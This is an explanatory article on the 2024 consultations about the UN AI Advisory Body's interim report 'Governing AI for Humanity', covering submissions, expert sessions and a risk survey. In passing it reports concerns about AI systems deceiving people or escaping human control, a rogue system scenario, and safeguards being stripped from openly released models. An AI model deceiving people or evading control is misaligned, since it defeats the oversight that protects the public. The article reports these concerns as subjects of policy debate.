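# The 2024 consultations on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report "Governing AI for Humanity"

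## The December 2023 interim report and the call for comments

"Governing AI for Humanity" is the title of two reports on how countries might govern artificial intelligence together. Both came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. The Advisory Body published an interim report on 21 December 2023 and asked governments, organisations and individuals to comment on it. Written submissions, meetings, expert sessions and two surveys followed. The final report came out on 19 September 2024, three days before the UN's Summit of the Future began in New York.

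### The Advisory Body and its mandate

Guterres had proposed such a group in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He chose the members from nominations by UN member states and from a public call for candidates. The UN counts more than 2,000 nominations, from which he selected 39 people from 33 countries. Some accounts give the number as 38, because the terms of reference provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary".

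The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. All members served in a personal capacity, so Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, did not formally speak for their companies. Hall and Hawes (2024), in *Making AI work for everyone*, thought that including Russia and China set the group apart from other international efforts. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, was a member of the group.

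A small secretariat in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (OSET) supported the work, which donors funded outside the UN's regular budget. The Envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also sat on the Advisory Body. The Secretary-General could extend the body's initial one-year term.

The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference, annexed to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to give a high-level analysis of options. The second, due by 31 August 2024, was to be "based on feedback to the first report" and could provide "detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI.

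So consultation was part of the job from the start. But the clause let the members decide how to weigh the feedback, and they did not have to show which comments had changed their minds. The word "may" also allowed them not to propose an agency, and they eventually proposed none. Other clauses also discouraged proposing one, since the members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

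### The case for global governance

The UN AI Advisory Body produced its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in under two months. The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The members had split into five working groups, on subjects that largely match the report's chapters, and this division shows in the text. Bryson (2024), in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, remarked that it reads "as if it had fragmented authorship". One passage on human rights norms refers to principle 4, although human rights are the subject of principle 5.

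The interim report's central claim is that the world has a "global governance deficit" in AI. Its reasoning is roughly as follows. A handful of companies in a few states control the technology and collect most of its rewards, while the harms fall unevenly elsewhere. AI systems cross borders, but national regulation typically doesn't. The many existing guides and principles tend to use the same words (fairness, accountability, transparency), but countries have not agreed on how to put them into practice, or even on a definition of AI. In many jurisdictions, governance can therefore amount to companies policing themselves. Many communities, particularly in the Global South, have had little part in the discussion.

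The members then argued for a role for the UN, which has universal membership and a Charter that all its members accept. This step is more contestable, because a gap in global governance does not by itself show that the UN should fill it. Readers in early 2024 had little evidence with which to judge this step. The members had compared nine existing initiatives, including the EU AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima Process and China's interim measures on AI services, but did not say what they had found missing in each. They also conceded that the UN "holds no panacea".

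### Opportunities and risks

The introduction has a case study on how AI could help with climate change, and the chapter on opportunities adds examples from science, public services and everyday assistance. Most of the chapter's argument, though, is about what the members called enablers: data, computing power and skilled people. Only rich states and large technology companies have ready access to these. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, estimated that more than 2.6 billion people still lacked internet access in 2023, a more basic obstacle than a shortage of AI chips. The members suggested a "distributed-CERN", a network of shared research facilities modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, as one remedy.

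The members declined to attempt a complete list of risks, calling that "a fool's errand". They looked briefly at technical failings such as bias and fabricated answers, at deliberate misuse, and at problems in how people and machines interact, such as excessive trust. Then they sorted risks by who or what could be harmed: individuals, groups, society, the economy, natural and financial systems, and values and norms. They drew a "red line" against weapons that select and harm people autonomously. They were much more guarded about the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence, reporting it as a concern and adding that people disagree about whether and how to assess it. They also worried about "missed uses", the benefits people forgo because they are too cautious.

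### The five guiding principles

The recommendations themselves come in two sets. Five principles were to guide the design of any new global institution for AI:

1. AI governance should include everyone and benefit everyone. All countries, large or small, should be able to take part, with deliberate help for groups that technology has tended to exclude, such as women.
2. Governments should govern AI in the public interest. "Do no harm" is too low a bar, and self-regulation is not enough; Member States need to enforce binding rules on those who build, deploy and use AI.
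3. Rules for AI should develop together with rules for data. That covers privacy protection and also "data commons", shared pools of public data for purposes such as health and climate research.
4. Governance should be universal, networked and adaptable. Every country should have a reason to join, existing institutions should do what they can, and companies, academics and civil society should have a place beside governments.
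5. Governance should rest on commitments that states have already made: the UN Charter, international human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members have set for 2030.

These are broad enough that few people would reject them outright. The second is the most open to dispute because it favours binding rules, while some governments, as the members acknowledged, prefer "non-binding nudges".

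### The seven institutional functions

The other set consists of seven tasks that an international system for AI should carry out. The UN AI Advisory Body arranged them in a figure by institutional "hardness", from scientific assessment at the soft end to compliance at the hard end. It did not define "hardness", but judging by the order, the word seems to mean roughly how much authority over states and companies a task would need.

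| Function, from soft to hard | What it would involve | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess AI's direction and effects | Independent experts report, perhaps every six months, on where AI is heading and what risks and benefits it brings | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make governance efforts compatible | A global framework, with endorsement at the UN, helps different countries' rules work together and ties them to international norms | 6–24 months |
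| 3. Align standards and safety frameworks | Countries develop common standards and ways of managing risk, and national AI safety institutes form a network | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI | Developers, especially in the Global South, get practical support: standards for labelling and testing data, rules for exchanging it, arrangements for liability and disputes | 12–24 months |
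| 5. Collaborate on talent, computing power and data | Countries pool resources so that academics, social entrepreneurs and civil society can build and study their own models | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | States report incidents and maintain a joint capacity to respond to serious ones | 36 months |
| 7. Secure compliance and accountability | States negotiate norms, binding or not, report on how they follow them and check compliance | 24–36 months |

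The times come from a separate table of 15 narrower tasks, which the members cross-referenced to the seven functions. They fit the idea of hardness well, because the members thought a scientific assessment could be running within a year and verification would take three years.

The interim report explains the functions largely by comparing them with existing institutions. Function 1 is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, although its assessments take years and the members had six months in mind. They compared function 6 to nuclear safety reporting and disease surveillance. They also suggested a "techno-prudential" approach, modelled on how central banks protect the financial system as a whole. Function 7 borrows from the World Trade Organization's handling of disputes and from the UN's Universal Periodic Review,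 in which states report on their human rights records.

The scale is less orderly than the figure suggests. The figure gives function 6 the mild label "reporting and peer review", but the text under that heading refers to "enforcement" and an emergency capacity that includes "off-switches", two of the toughest items in the table of narrower tasks. On function 7, by contrast, the members wrote only that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level. Commenters could have understood function 6 differently depending on whether they worked from the figure or the text.

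### Functions first, institutions later

The members listed tasks but mostly left open who would perform them. They wrote that "individual institutions or a network of institutions" could do so, and they did not propose any single model "at this stage". They called this approach "form follows function". In February 2024, Hall and Hawes explained it as settling the principles and functions first, then consulting further on the institutional structures that would put them into practice. They still hoped the final report would give detailed recommendations for a new agency.

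Commenters could therefore dispute whether the world needed a given function, or accept the function and dispute whether performing it required building something new. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* lists such questions, including whether the UN should create its own institutions or rely on existing UN bodies to adapt rules that already bind states and companies.

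The report leaned slightly toward creating a new body. Under principle 4, the members wrote that coordination and supervision would need "a new organizational structure" alongside the existing bodies. One of the sample questions at the end of the report was what arrangement would best empower "a new institution or set of institutions", so a government that wanted no new body had to argue against the question's wording.

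### The form and its rules

In the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* call for comments, officials invited individuals, groups and organisations to send their views through an online form. Respondents such as Bryson and Saad (2024), in *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, later posted its headings together with their answers. The form had six boxes:

- opportunities and enablers
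- risks and challenges
- the guiding principles
- the institutional functions
- other comments on international governance
- any other feedback

Each box took at most 3,000 characters, or about 450 words, and respondents could leave any of them blank. A full response could therefore run to about 2,700 words. That was enough to state a position and suggest some edits, but hardly enough to work out the design of a new institution, which was the question the interim report had left most open. Bryson came close to the limit in several boxes and also published an annotated copy of the whole report.

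The form was in English only, for which the UN apologised, blaming limits of "resource and time". This was an awkward restriction for a consultation that had inclusion as its first principle and sought views from the Global South. The UN also warned in the notice that all online submissions would count as "public and sharable". It said only that the secretariat might contact respondents for more information and that their comments "may be considered" in drafting the final report.

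OSET also asked some organisations directly for comments. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, described its contribution as a response to such a request.

### The Summit and the deadline

The press release from the UN (2023) gave the deadline for comments as 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 31 March 2024, a little over fourteen weeks after the report's publication. The date followed from the schedule for the Summit of the Future, which the UN General Assembly had fixed for 22 and 23 September 2024. Guterres wanted the Advisory Body's recommendations to feed into the preparations. In launch remarks that the UN (2023) published, he said "we are against the clock" and singled out the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that Member States were to adopt at the Summit.

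The date of the Summit in September explains most of the schedule. A final report due on 31 August would reach governments about three weeks before the Summit. After the form closed in March, the members had five months to read the comments, hold the remaining consultations, agree on recommendations and write them up. The further round on institutions that Hall and Hawes described also had to fit into those five months. The members missed the August deadline by 19 days.

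The form probably stayed open past 31 March, though the evidence is thin. A comment under *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the UN had extended the deadline and was still accepting submissions. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, dated its response, APC's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), to May. That is consistent with an extension, but APC may have published the text weeks after submitting it, or submitted it late. The UN does not seem to have publicly announced an extension.

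The UN does not appear to have published the full set of submissions. The web page for the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives only totals: more than 250 submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The notice had said that submissions within the scope of the request "may be made public", which did not commit the UN to publishing them. Outsiders can read only the responses that submitters or others chose to post, and cannot check how well those represent the rest.

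## Written submissions, January to March 2024

On draft slides from late 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body put "43 countries, all regions" beside its total of more than 250 written submissions. It probably meant the countries that respondents came from, but the slides do not confirm this, and they are inconsistent elsewhere, giving the number of expert sessions as both 18 and 16. If so, the submissions came from fewer than a quarter of the UN's 193 Member States. The Advisory Body reported that over 150 organisations and about 100 individuals responded, but it does not seem to have published a breakdown by region or sector.

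### Who published a response

At least sixteen responses are public, in full or as summaries on respondents' websites. They make up about 6 per cent of the total and are not a representative sample. Most came from Europe and North America, and only three from organisations based in the Global South. Groups that do policy work have good reason to publish what they send to the UN, while private citizens have very little. The published responses are therefore more useful for their arguments than for counts of how many favoured something, which give almost no information about the other 230 or so.

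No government or AI developer appears to have published a response, though some may have written privately. Companies' views appear only in three filings by business associations. The OECD's contribution is the closest thing to a government document, but the OECD added a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own and did not necessarily reflect those of its member countries.

Responsible AI UK, a national research network, invited its partners to contribute to a joint submission. It collected 13 survey responses and held a video call for 20 people on 22 February 2024 to gather ideas on a shared whiteboard. Volunteers then drafted the sections and revised the text in rounds. Kiden, Stahl, Townsend and colleagues (2024) published the result, *Responsible AI Governance*, under 25 names. Its topics range from AI lessons in primary schools to quantum computing, and it has no central demand.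 The group complained that the timeline was very short for a network of its size, although it held the call nine weeks after the interim report came out.

One submission came from a group of philosophers and other researchers, mostly from Oxford and New York University. Saad, of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, wrote it with help from two colleagues, and 17 people signed it in a personal capacity. It concentrates on a few subjects and proposes replacement wording for particular paragraphs of the interim report.

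### Power and its remedies

The interim report stated that AI's benefits were "accruing largely to a handful of states, companies, and individuals". In *RIA provides feedback on the UN’s interim report on AI governance*, the policy research group Research ICT Africa agreed, but wanted the Advisory Body to say more about what drives the inequality and to call for redress and redistribution, because the Global South bears a disproportionate share of the harm.

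Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås, who writes on trade policy, thought the same line premature. In a blog post based on a March submission, Nordås (2024) argued that only large companies and rich governments can afford the first investments in a technology like AI, but that the gains spread once it is part of everyday software. Early research had found that AI helped the least experienced workers most. But many people can gain from using AI while a few companies keep the profits and control the computing power, so Nordås' evidence does little to answer Research ICT Africa's complaint about control.

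Several critics accepted that power was concentrated and asked what the Advisory Body would do about it. APC wanted the next version of the report to name specific measures against the concentration of AI knowledge and power, and to put safety ahead of profit. On principle 1, on inclusion, it asked for public funding to give women everywhere safe access to AI infrastructure, and wanted the report to treat women and girls as builders of AI as well as people affected by it.

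David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, criticized the interim report in a February 2024 commentary for Tech Policy Press, which was not a submission to the consultation. He found it puzzling that the Advisory Body's members had made concentrated power their central problem without mentioning competition policy, the usual legal tool for breaking it up.

Principle 3, on data, drew a similar complaint that its reasoning was unfinished. Kaye asked how a government should resolve conflicts between privacy and the use of data in an AI system. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights organisation, thought that combining data protection with "data commons" could make the principle meaningless. It wanted a rule against training AI on data from public services without the knowledge and consent of the people concerned. Kiden and colleagues suggested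 considering other arrangements, such as cooperatives that pool their members' data, or Indigenous peoples' control over their own data.

Gurumurthy and Ashraf (2024), of the Indian non-profit IT for Change, wrote *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report*, a paper linked to a meeting in May. They wanted communities to keep sovereignty over data that others collect from them and to share in the benefits. They also wanted controls on access to public data, to stop companies from free-riding on it.

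### Human rights

Derechos Digitales wanted human rights moved from principle 5 to principle 1 and applied across all the other principles. It argued that the UN's legitimacy in this field comes from its Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kaye also thought principle 5 could have come first. He pointed out that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office, which had already done significant work on AI.

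Derechos Digitales proposed human rights impact assessments at every stage of an AI system's life, open to the public and to the people affected. It also wanted a moratorium on remote biometric recognition, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces.

Respondents disagreed on whether it is acceptable to weigh rights against benefits. IT for Change wanted rights to be non-negotiable in any risk assessment. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, argued similarly in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) that efficiency gains cannot simply outweigh an infringement of human rights.

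DTH-Lab, a group working on digital technology and health, favoured more weighing of risks against benefits. It asked the Advisory Body to reword principle 2 from governing AI "in the public interest" to maximising its "public value". It argued that an AI system either is or isn't in the public interest, whereas an assessment of public value can compare the risks and benefits of a particular use and consider who bears the risks and who benefits. The assessment would also cover safeguards and the correction of harms. Still, a hospital system that helps most patients but discriminates against a few might pass DTH-Lab's test, while it would fail the one IT for Change wanted.

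USCIB, a US business council, also preferred to judge AI by its specific uses and wanted separate responsibilities for those who develop a system and those who deploy it.

Respondents agreed more about the environment. AlgorithmWatch, IT for Change, Kaye, and Kiden and colleagues all thought the interim report gave too little attention to AI's environmental harms. But respondents disagreed about Box 1, a case study on climate change. Bryson called it "superb" for showing how AI can make a complex system easier to understand. AlgorithmWatch thought it was sarcastic at best to present AI for disaster relief as a way of fighting climate change, given how much energy and water AI uses. Derechos Digitales wanted to delete Box 2, a list of other beneficial uses, saying it encouraged the idea that technology can solve social problems by itself. Bryson, who found its writing muddled, was also willing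 to drop it.

### Existential risk and precaution

Saad's group objected to paragraph 29 of the interim report, which used guarded wording about the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The signatories thought readmight take this wording as a reason to doubt the threat. They proposed saying instead that many experts believe AI will pose an existential threat in the coming decades, and that governments should look for ways to reduce it despite the uncertainty, as with pandemics and nuclear war. They also wanted the report to adopt the precautionary principle as a guiding principle, using wording from the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

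AlgorithmWatch thought the interim report already went too far toward "existential threat" rhetoric, which it attributed to longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously) and to money from technology firms and investors. It feared that this rhetoric distracts from existing harms, and that people could use it to justify harming others now for a greater good later.

Neither response contains much about how likely a catastrophe is. Saad's group relied on expert opinion. AlgorithmWatch pointed to who funds the idea and what it takes attention from, but a claim's funding cannot settle whether it is true. The point about attention is harder to dismiss, because a short report has to leave things out, but AlgorithmWatch would also need to show that work on the two kinds of harm competes.

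Bryson was also sceptical, but because she regards AI as a collection of software techniques and so thought it meaningless to ask what "AI" will do. She suggested comparing the interim report's rogue system escaping control to stock market "flash crashes", which people have so far resolved quickly. She wanted the members to embrace binding rules and drop the report's mention of existential threat, which was far more disputed.

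The precautionary principle had broader support than the argument about extinction. DTH-Lab endorsed it as normal practice in public health. APC applied it to functions 1 and 7 and wanted developers to halt risky work that passed a threshold set in advance. The Advisory Body's members could have adopted the principle without taking a side on extinction.

For function 6, on emergencies, Saad's group also wanted governments to rehearse crises together. One scenario was an openly released model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. The group suggested that states could agree beforehand how to respond if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power, possibly by pausing development together.

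Some respondents were concerned about open release and asked the members to remove the promotion of open-source models from function 5. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. APC instead wanted more promotion of open source, which it valued for collaboration and digital rights. Nordås noted that the interim report seemed to favour openness in some places and warn against it in others.

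Their most unusual request concerned the moral standing of AI systems. Principle 1 was that AI should be governed "by and for the benefit of all". They wanted to drop "by" because infants, animals and future people cannot take part in governing, and future AI systems whose interests could matter might not be able to either. In one survey they cited, only 9.69 per cent of philosophers of mind rejected consciousness in future AI systems. This does not mean that the rest believed in it, but they asked only that governance take account of the possibility and include tests for signs of consciousness.

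### Binding rules and voluntary practice

AlgorithmWatch called the interim report's seven functions "shockingly under-ambitious". By its count, six of them involved only observation, soft law or self-regulation. That count fits the labels in the report's figure better than it fits the text, which includes enforcement and off-switches under function 6. AlgorithmWatch accepted that a binding global treaty was unrealistic while conflicts between countries were increasing. It wanted the Advisory Body to rework paragraph 62 around binding rules, study existing laws and explain how other countries could adapt them.

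In their comments on principle 2, Kiden and colleagues also wanted legally binding norms to supplement non-binding ones. Their example was the UK Post Office scandal, in which faulty software led to more than 900 sub-postmasters being wrongly convicted. The software was an accounting system, which most people would not call AI, but the case illustrates how long victims can wait when nobody has to answer for a computer's mistakes. They thought countries should develop enforceable rules at home before the UN tried to do so globally, because people need courts that can provide a remedy.

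The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade group, and WITSA, an international alliance of technology associations, argued in a joint submission that regulating the development and deployment of AI was "well beyond the UN's international role". They wrote that the UN should first study how existing national rules and industry standards were working, and should not endorse requirements for companies to open up their models or disclose trade secrets. CCIA (2024), another technology trade association, made a milder request for flexible approaches that support innovation.

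Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, was less interested in who makes the rules. In *PAI’s Response to the UN’s Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* (2024), it argued that the principles urgently needed translating into practical guidance. It offered its own guidance for companies that release large models, which covers measures such as labelling synthetic media and documenting how others may use a model, and suggested that the UN build such measures into risk monitoring. The guidance is useful, but it depends on companies choosing to follow it, which was AlgorithmWatch's complaint about most of the functions proposed in the interim report.

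### Common rules or national ones

Function 2 was interoperability, the interim report's term for making different countries' rules work together. Derechos Digitales wanted to remove every reference to legal interoperability until someone had worked out what it implied. It feared that countries would converge on weak rules and lose the power to keep out products harmful in their own circumstances. Kaye asked why interoperability was the solution if concentration was the problem, and what it offered besides predictability for multinational corporations.

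Apollo Research is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving their users. In its submission of 30 March, *Interim Report* (2024), it warned that unscrupulous companies could exploit differences between countries. For instance, governments might disagree on how much a company can change a model before having to test it again.

Both sides feared that companies would escape strict rules. A common minimum that lets countries go further would address much of each side's concern, and Apollo did want room for national variation. But Derechos Digitales distrusted even minimum standards, because they can miss local problems and become the most that anyone does.

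### New institutions or existing ones

Apollo made the most detailed proposal for a new body, a UN AI Observatory with three jobs:

- For functions 1 and 5, it would advance the science of testing AI, by connecting researchers with funding and computing power and holding a yearly conference.
- For function 3, it would run a protected channel through which national AI safety institutes could share what they learn. Apollo doubted that every country would have adequate testing of its own within five years.
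- For function 6, it would keep a database of harms and near misses. Companies and national databases would report to it, and where a country had no database, the Observatory would collect the reports and pass them to the government.

Apollo called the Observatory's remit "light-touch". That describes the first two jobs, but Apollo also imagined the Observatory coordinating the rapid removal of a harmful system from markets around the world, which would require cooperation that states might refuse. Bryson asked the Advisory Body's members not to call governance bodies "observatories", because the word suggests that AI, like the stars, is beyond anyone's control.

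Others preferred to start with existing institutions. APC agreed that a dedicated UN body could be valuable but worried about bureaucracy and budgets. It argued that existing UN bodies often fall short because they lack money and political commitment, and that a new one would not solve that problem. The Consumer Technology Association and WITSA opposed any new supervisor that would overlap with national authorities, mainly because of compliance costs. The OECD, which has its own AI principles and incident database, wrote that a global framework should build on the efforts of other institutions.

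Bryson thought UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI had already done the work of function 2. Nordås wanted the members to list the problems that AI raises, see which ones existing institutions could handle and create new bodies only for the rest. Copyright would go to the World Intellectual Property Organization and data flows to the World Trade Organization, which Nordås admitted had been unable to make progress. This argument depends partly on a forecast that artificial general intelligence was "most likely decades away", so it weakens if such systems arrive sooner.

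Derechos Digitales complained that the members cited institutions from CERN to ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, without explaining why they were relevant to AI. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) tried to fill that gap in *AI Global Governance*. Their draft study, aimed at the Advisory Body but apparently not submitted through the form, examined how 17 existing or proposed mechanisms affect human rights. CERN did well on openness and independence but gave civil society no apparent say in decisions. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reserves a board seat for civil society, but the people who receive its vaccines have no direct voice. Canales, McDonald and Barber recommended starting with research, risk monitoring and coordination, and building more consensus before attempting the rest. They also wanted the UN to do a full human rights impact assessment before creating any new body.

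A speaker at a press conference in August 2024 said online submissions had confirmed the "global governance deficit" (UN Geneva, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024). APC and Research ICT Africa agreed that there was a deficit, but the Consumer Technology Association and WITSA described a field already crowded with regulators and standards bodies. Bryson wanted the UN to help coordinate others' efforts and to leave more room for national sovereignty.

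## Meetings, expert sessions and surveys, January to August 2024

While the form was open, members of the Advisory Body and OSET staff also presented the interim report at meetings and collected reactions. An annex to the Advisory Body's final report lists 47 "engagements" between 5 January and 29 May 2024, each with a date and a region.

| Region given in the annex | Entries |
|---|---|
| Europe | 15 |
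| Global | 10 |
| North America | 7 |
| Asia | 6 |
| Latin America | 3 |
| Africa | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 |
| Middle East | 2 |

Europe and North America account for 22 of the 37 entries not labelled "Global". The region labels mostly seem to describe where people met, so they are a poor guide to who took part. A dialogue between the OECD and the African Union is labelled European, as is a session of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which has members from every region. The labels are also inconsistent, with a Moscow university listed under Europe and the Russian Internet Governance Forum under Eastern Europe.

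Judging by their titles, only five of the 47 were dedicated to gathering views: one in Berlin, one in Brussels, two in Africa and the first meetings of a "consultative network". Four look like briefings for governments, three for all Member States and one for the Latin American and Caribbean group. Three were visits, to China, to Silicon Valley, and to Brussels and Paris. The other 35 were mostly appearances at events that would have happened anyway, such as Davos, the Mobile World Congress and a G7 meeting in Italy. Conference panels can reach large audiences but leave little time for responses.

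The Advisory Body does not appear to have published minutes of these meetings. In the final report, the members mentioned some of what they had heard, usually without saying where they had heard it. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, worried that inconsistent standards were raising their costs. Others wanted a fuller survey of existing efforts to govern AI than the interim report had provided.

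### The African expert meeting

One of the two African meetings took place on 25 March 2024, from 2 to 4 pm South African time. The hosts wrote in the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG experts engaged in key AI policy processes* (2024) that they had worked directly with the Advisory Body, and that participants were to "define African priorities for the global governance of AI".

*Submission to the UN on the UN Interim Report on Governing AI* (Stone, Adeleke and Adams, 2023) lists just over 30 institutions that took part. The page is dated 2023, although the meeting was in 2024. An equal share of the two hours would have given each institution less than four minutes. Participants included Nigeria's communications ministry, South Africa's Human Rights Commission, the African Development Bank, universities, AI start-ups and a railway safety regulator. Some came from organisations based outside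 Africa, including Google, Mozilla, the Atlantic Council and the London School of Economics.

It is unclear what the experts asked for. Neither account of the meeting lists their priorities, although the Global Center also made a submission to the Advisory Body. The closest substitute is Research ICT Africa's written response, which called for redress and redistribution, but it came from a single organisation. The annex entry for the March meeting also names the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which wrote in a later submission to a different UN process that AI brings African people opportunities and challenges unlike those elsewhere. That statement is too general to show what the experts wanted in 2024.

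The gap matters because the members had few other ways to learn what African governments and experts thought. By their count, 48 of Africa's 54 states had not joined any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

### The deep dives

Between 29 March and 24 May, more than 500 experts took part in the Advisory Body's "deep dives", online sessions that each covered a single theme. The deadline for written comments was 31 March, so all the sessions except the first, on education, took place after it. The members could raise points from the written comments with the experts, but most respondents had no chance to comment on what the experts said.

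In the text of the final report, the members put the number of deep dives at 18. Their annex has 19 sessions on 15 themes:

- three sessions on peace and security
- two each on agriculture and on standards
- one each on education, intellectual property, children, faith, open source and the direction of technology, society, gender, data, work, the environment, health, and the rule of law, human rights and democracy

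Same-day sessions do not explain the difference. Both agriculture sessions fell on the same day, and so did both standards sessions, but counting each pair once gives 17.

None of the titles refers to competition policy, which David Kaye had found missing from the interim report, or to catastrophic risk, which Saad's group had wanted the members to treat more seriously. Experts may still have discussed both under other headings.

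The members linked three boxes in the final report to these discussions. They did not name the experts or say how many supported a proposal, and they mixed the experts' views with their own.

The box on children contains the most specific proposals. Governments would require an assessment of an AI system's effects on children, and developers would build in safety features and restrictions from the start. Children would have a say in the design and a right to disengage from the technology. The box also calls for long-term research into how AI affects children's development, but rules out using children as subjects for AI experiments. These two aims can conflict, because although researchers can observe children who already use a product, testing whether a safer design works better would probably involve an experiment.

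The main social concern was personalisation. People might talk mostly to an AI system trained on their own data, or watch an endless feed of video it produces to suit their tastes, and become isolated or addicted. Suggested remedies included designing products without addictive features and spending public money on libraries, sports facilities and the arts.

The same box covers deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. It describes voluntary labelling by companies as a useful first step but not enough, and calls for binding commitments and shared technical standards for tracing where content came from. It also proposes quickly removing deceptive content that causes "harm or societal divisions", a phrase that a government could apply to much ordinary political argument. The members asked for safeguards against censorship but did not say what these would be.

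The third box, on open and closed AI systems, treats openness as a matter of degree, since a developer can release any or all of a model's weights, code and training data. Open systems are easier for outsiders to study and build on, while closed ones give their developers more control. The members favoured a middle course they called "meaningful openness", in which developers disclose enough about their training data for others to audit it. They also warned of "open-washing", where companies describe a model as more open than it is.

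This box is weaker than the other two. It states that open-source models are mostly available through application programming interfaces, which let people use a model without obtaining a copy. That better describes closed commercial models, and a chart in the same box lists such access separately from downloadable models. Its text also says little about the loss of safeguards in openly released models, which had troubled some people who sent written responses.

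### The Risk Global Pulse Check

OSET ran two surveys at the Advisory Body's request. The first, the Risk Global Pulse Check, was open from 13 to 25 May. OSET invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, including those who had joined the deep dives. It invited more people during the survey, through regional networks and on the recommendation of early respondents, to reach regions often underrepresented in discussions of AI.

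In all, 348 people from 68 countries replied. Half of them (175) were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group (WEOG), which has 29 of the UN's 193 members and here includes the United States. Americans made up 21 per cent of respondents. Another 67 respondents were from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe. WEOG's share was higher by residence, at 57 per cent, because more respondents had moved to WEOG countries than had left them.

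The main question was how concerned respondents were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. Respondents also rated 14 kinds of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The percentages below show how many gave a rating of 4 or 5, and the other columns give average scores.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | WEOG | Non-WEOG | Men | Women |
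|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 | 3.61 | 4.21 |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.98 |
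| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 | 3.48 | 3.92 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.83 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.72 |
| Harm to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.53 |
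| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 3.16 |

Information integrity, which covers disinformation and impersonation, came first largely because of the WEOG respondents. Those from other regions were, on average, slightly more worried about states using AI in war.

Non-WEOG respondents gave higher scores for 12 of the 14 harms, but their scores varied by region. On the overall question, Africans averaged 4.26, while people from Asia and the Pacific averaged 3.79, below the WEOG average of 3.93. With groups of this size and answers this varied, chance could produce regional gaps of about a quarter of a point even in a random sample. Only the gaps for inaccurate information, unintended autonomous actions and harmful use by companies are larger than that.

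Gender made more difference. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, by more than a quarter of a point for ten of them. The gaps were widest for human rights violations and discrimination. Technical expertise, which more of the men had, doesn't explain the gap. It made almost no difference to the overall score by itself, and among the 127 respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI, women still averaged 4.07 on the overall question and men 3.89.

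Fewer than half were concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended, such as deceiving people or escaping human control. OSET asked only about the period to November 2025, and a respondent could have thought loss of control the gravest danger but expected it later, so this result does not settle the dispute over existential risk in the written submissions. Of those who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

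About 74 per cent of respondents expected technical change in AI to accelerate over the next 18 months, and 89 per cent expected the same of adoption. OSET had asked them to compare those 18 months with only the previous three months. Half said they had become more concerned about AI's harms during those three months, and almost nobody had become less concerned.

OSET also asked an open question about who was most at risk. Of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the Global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

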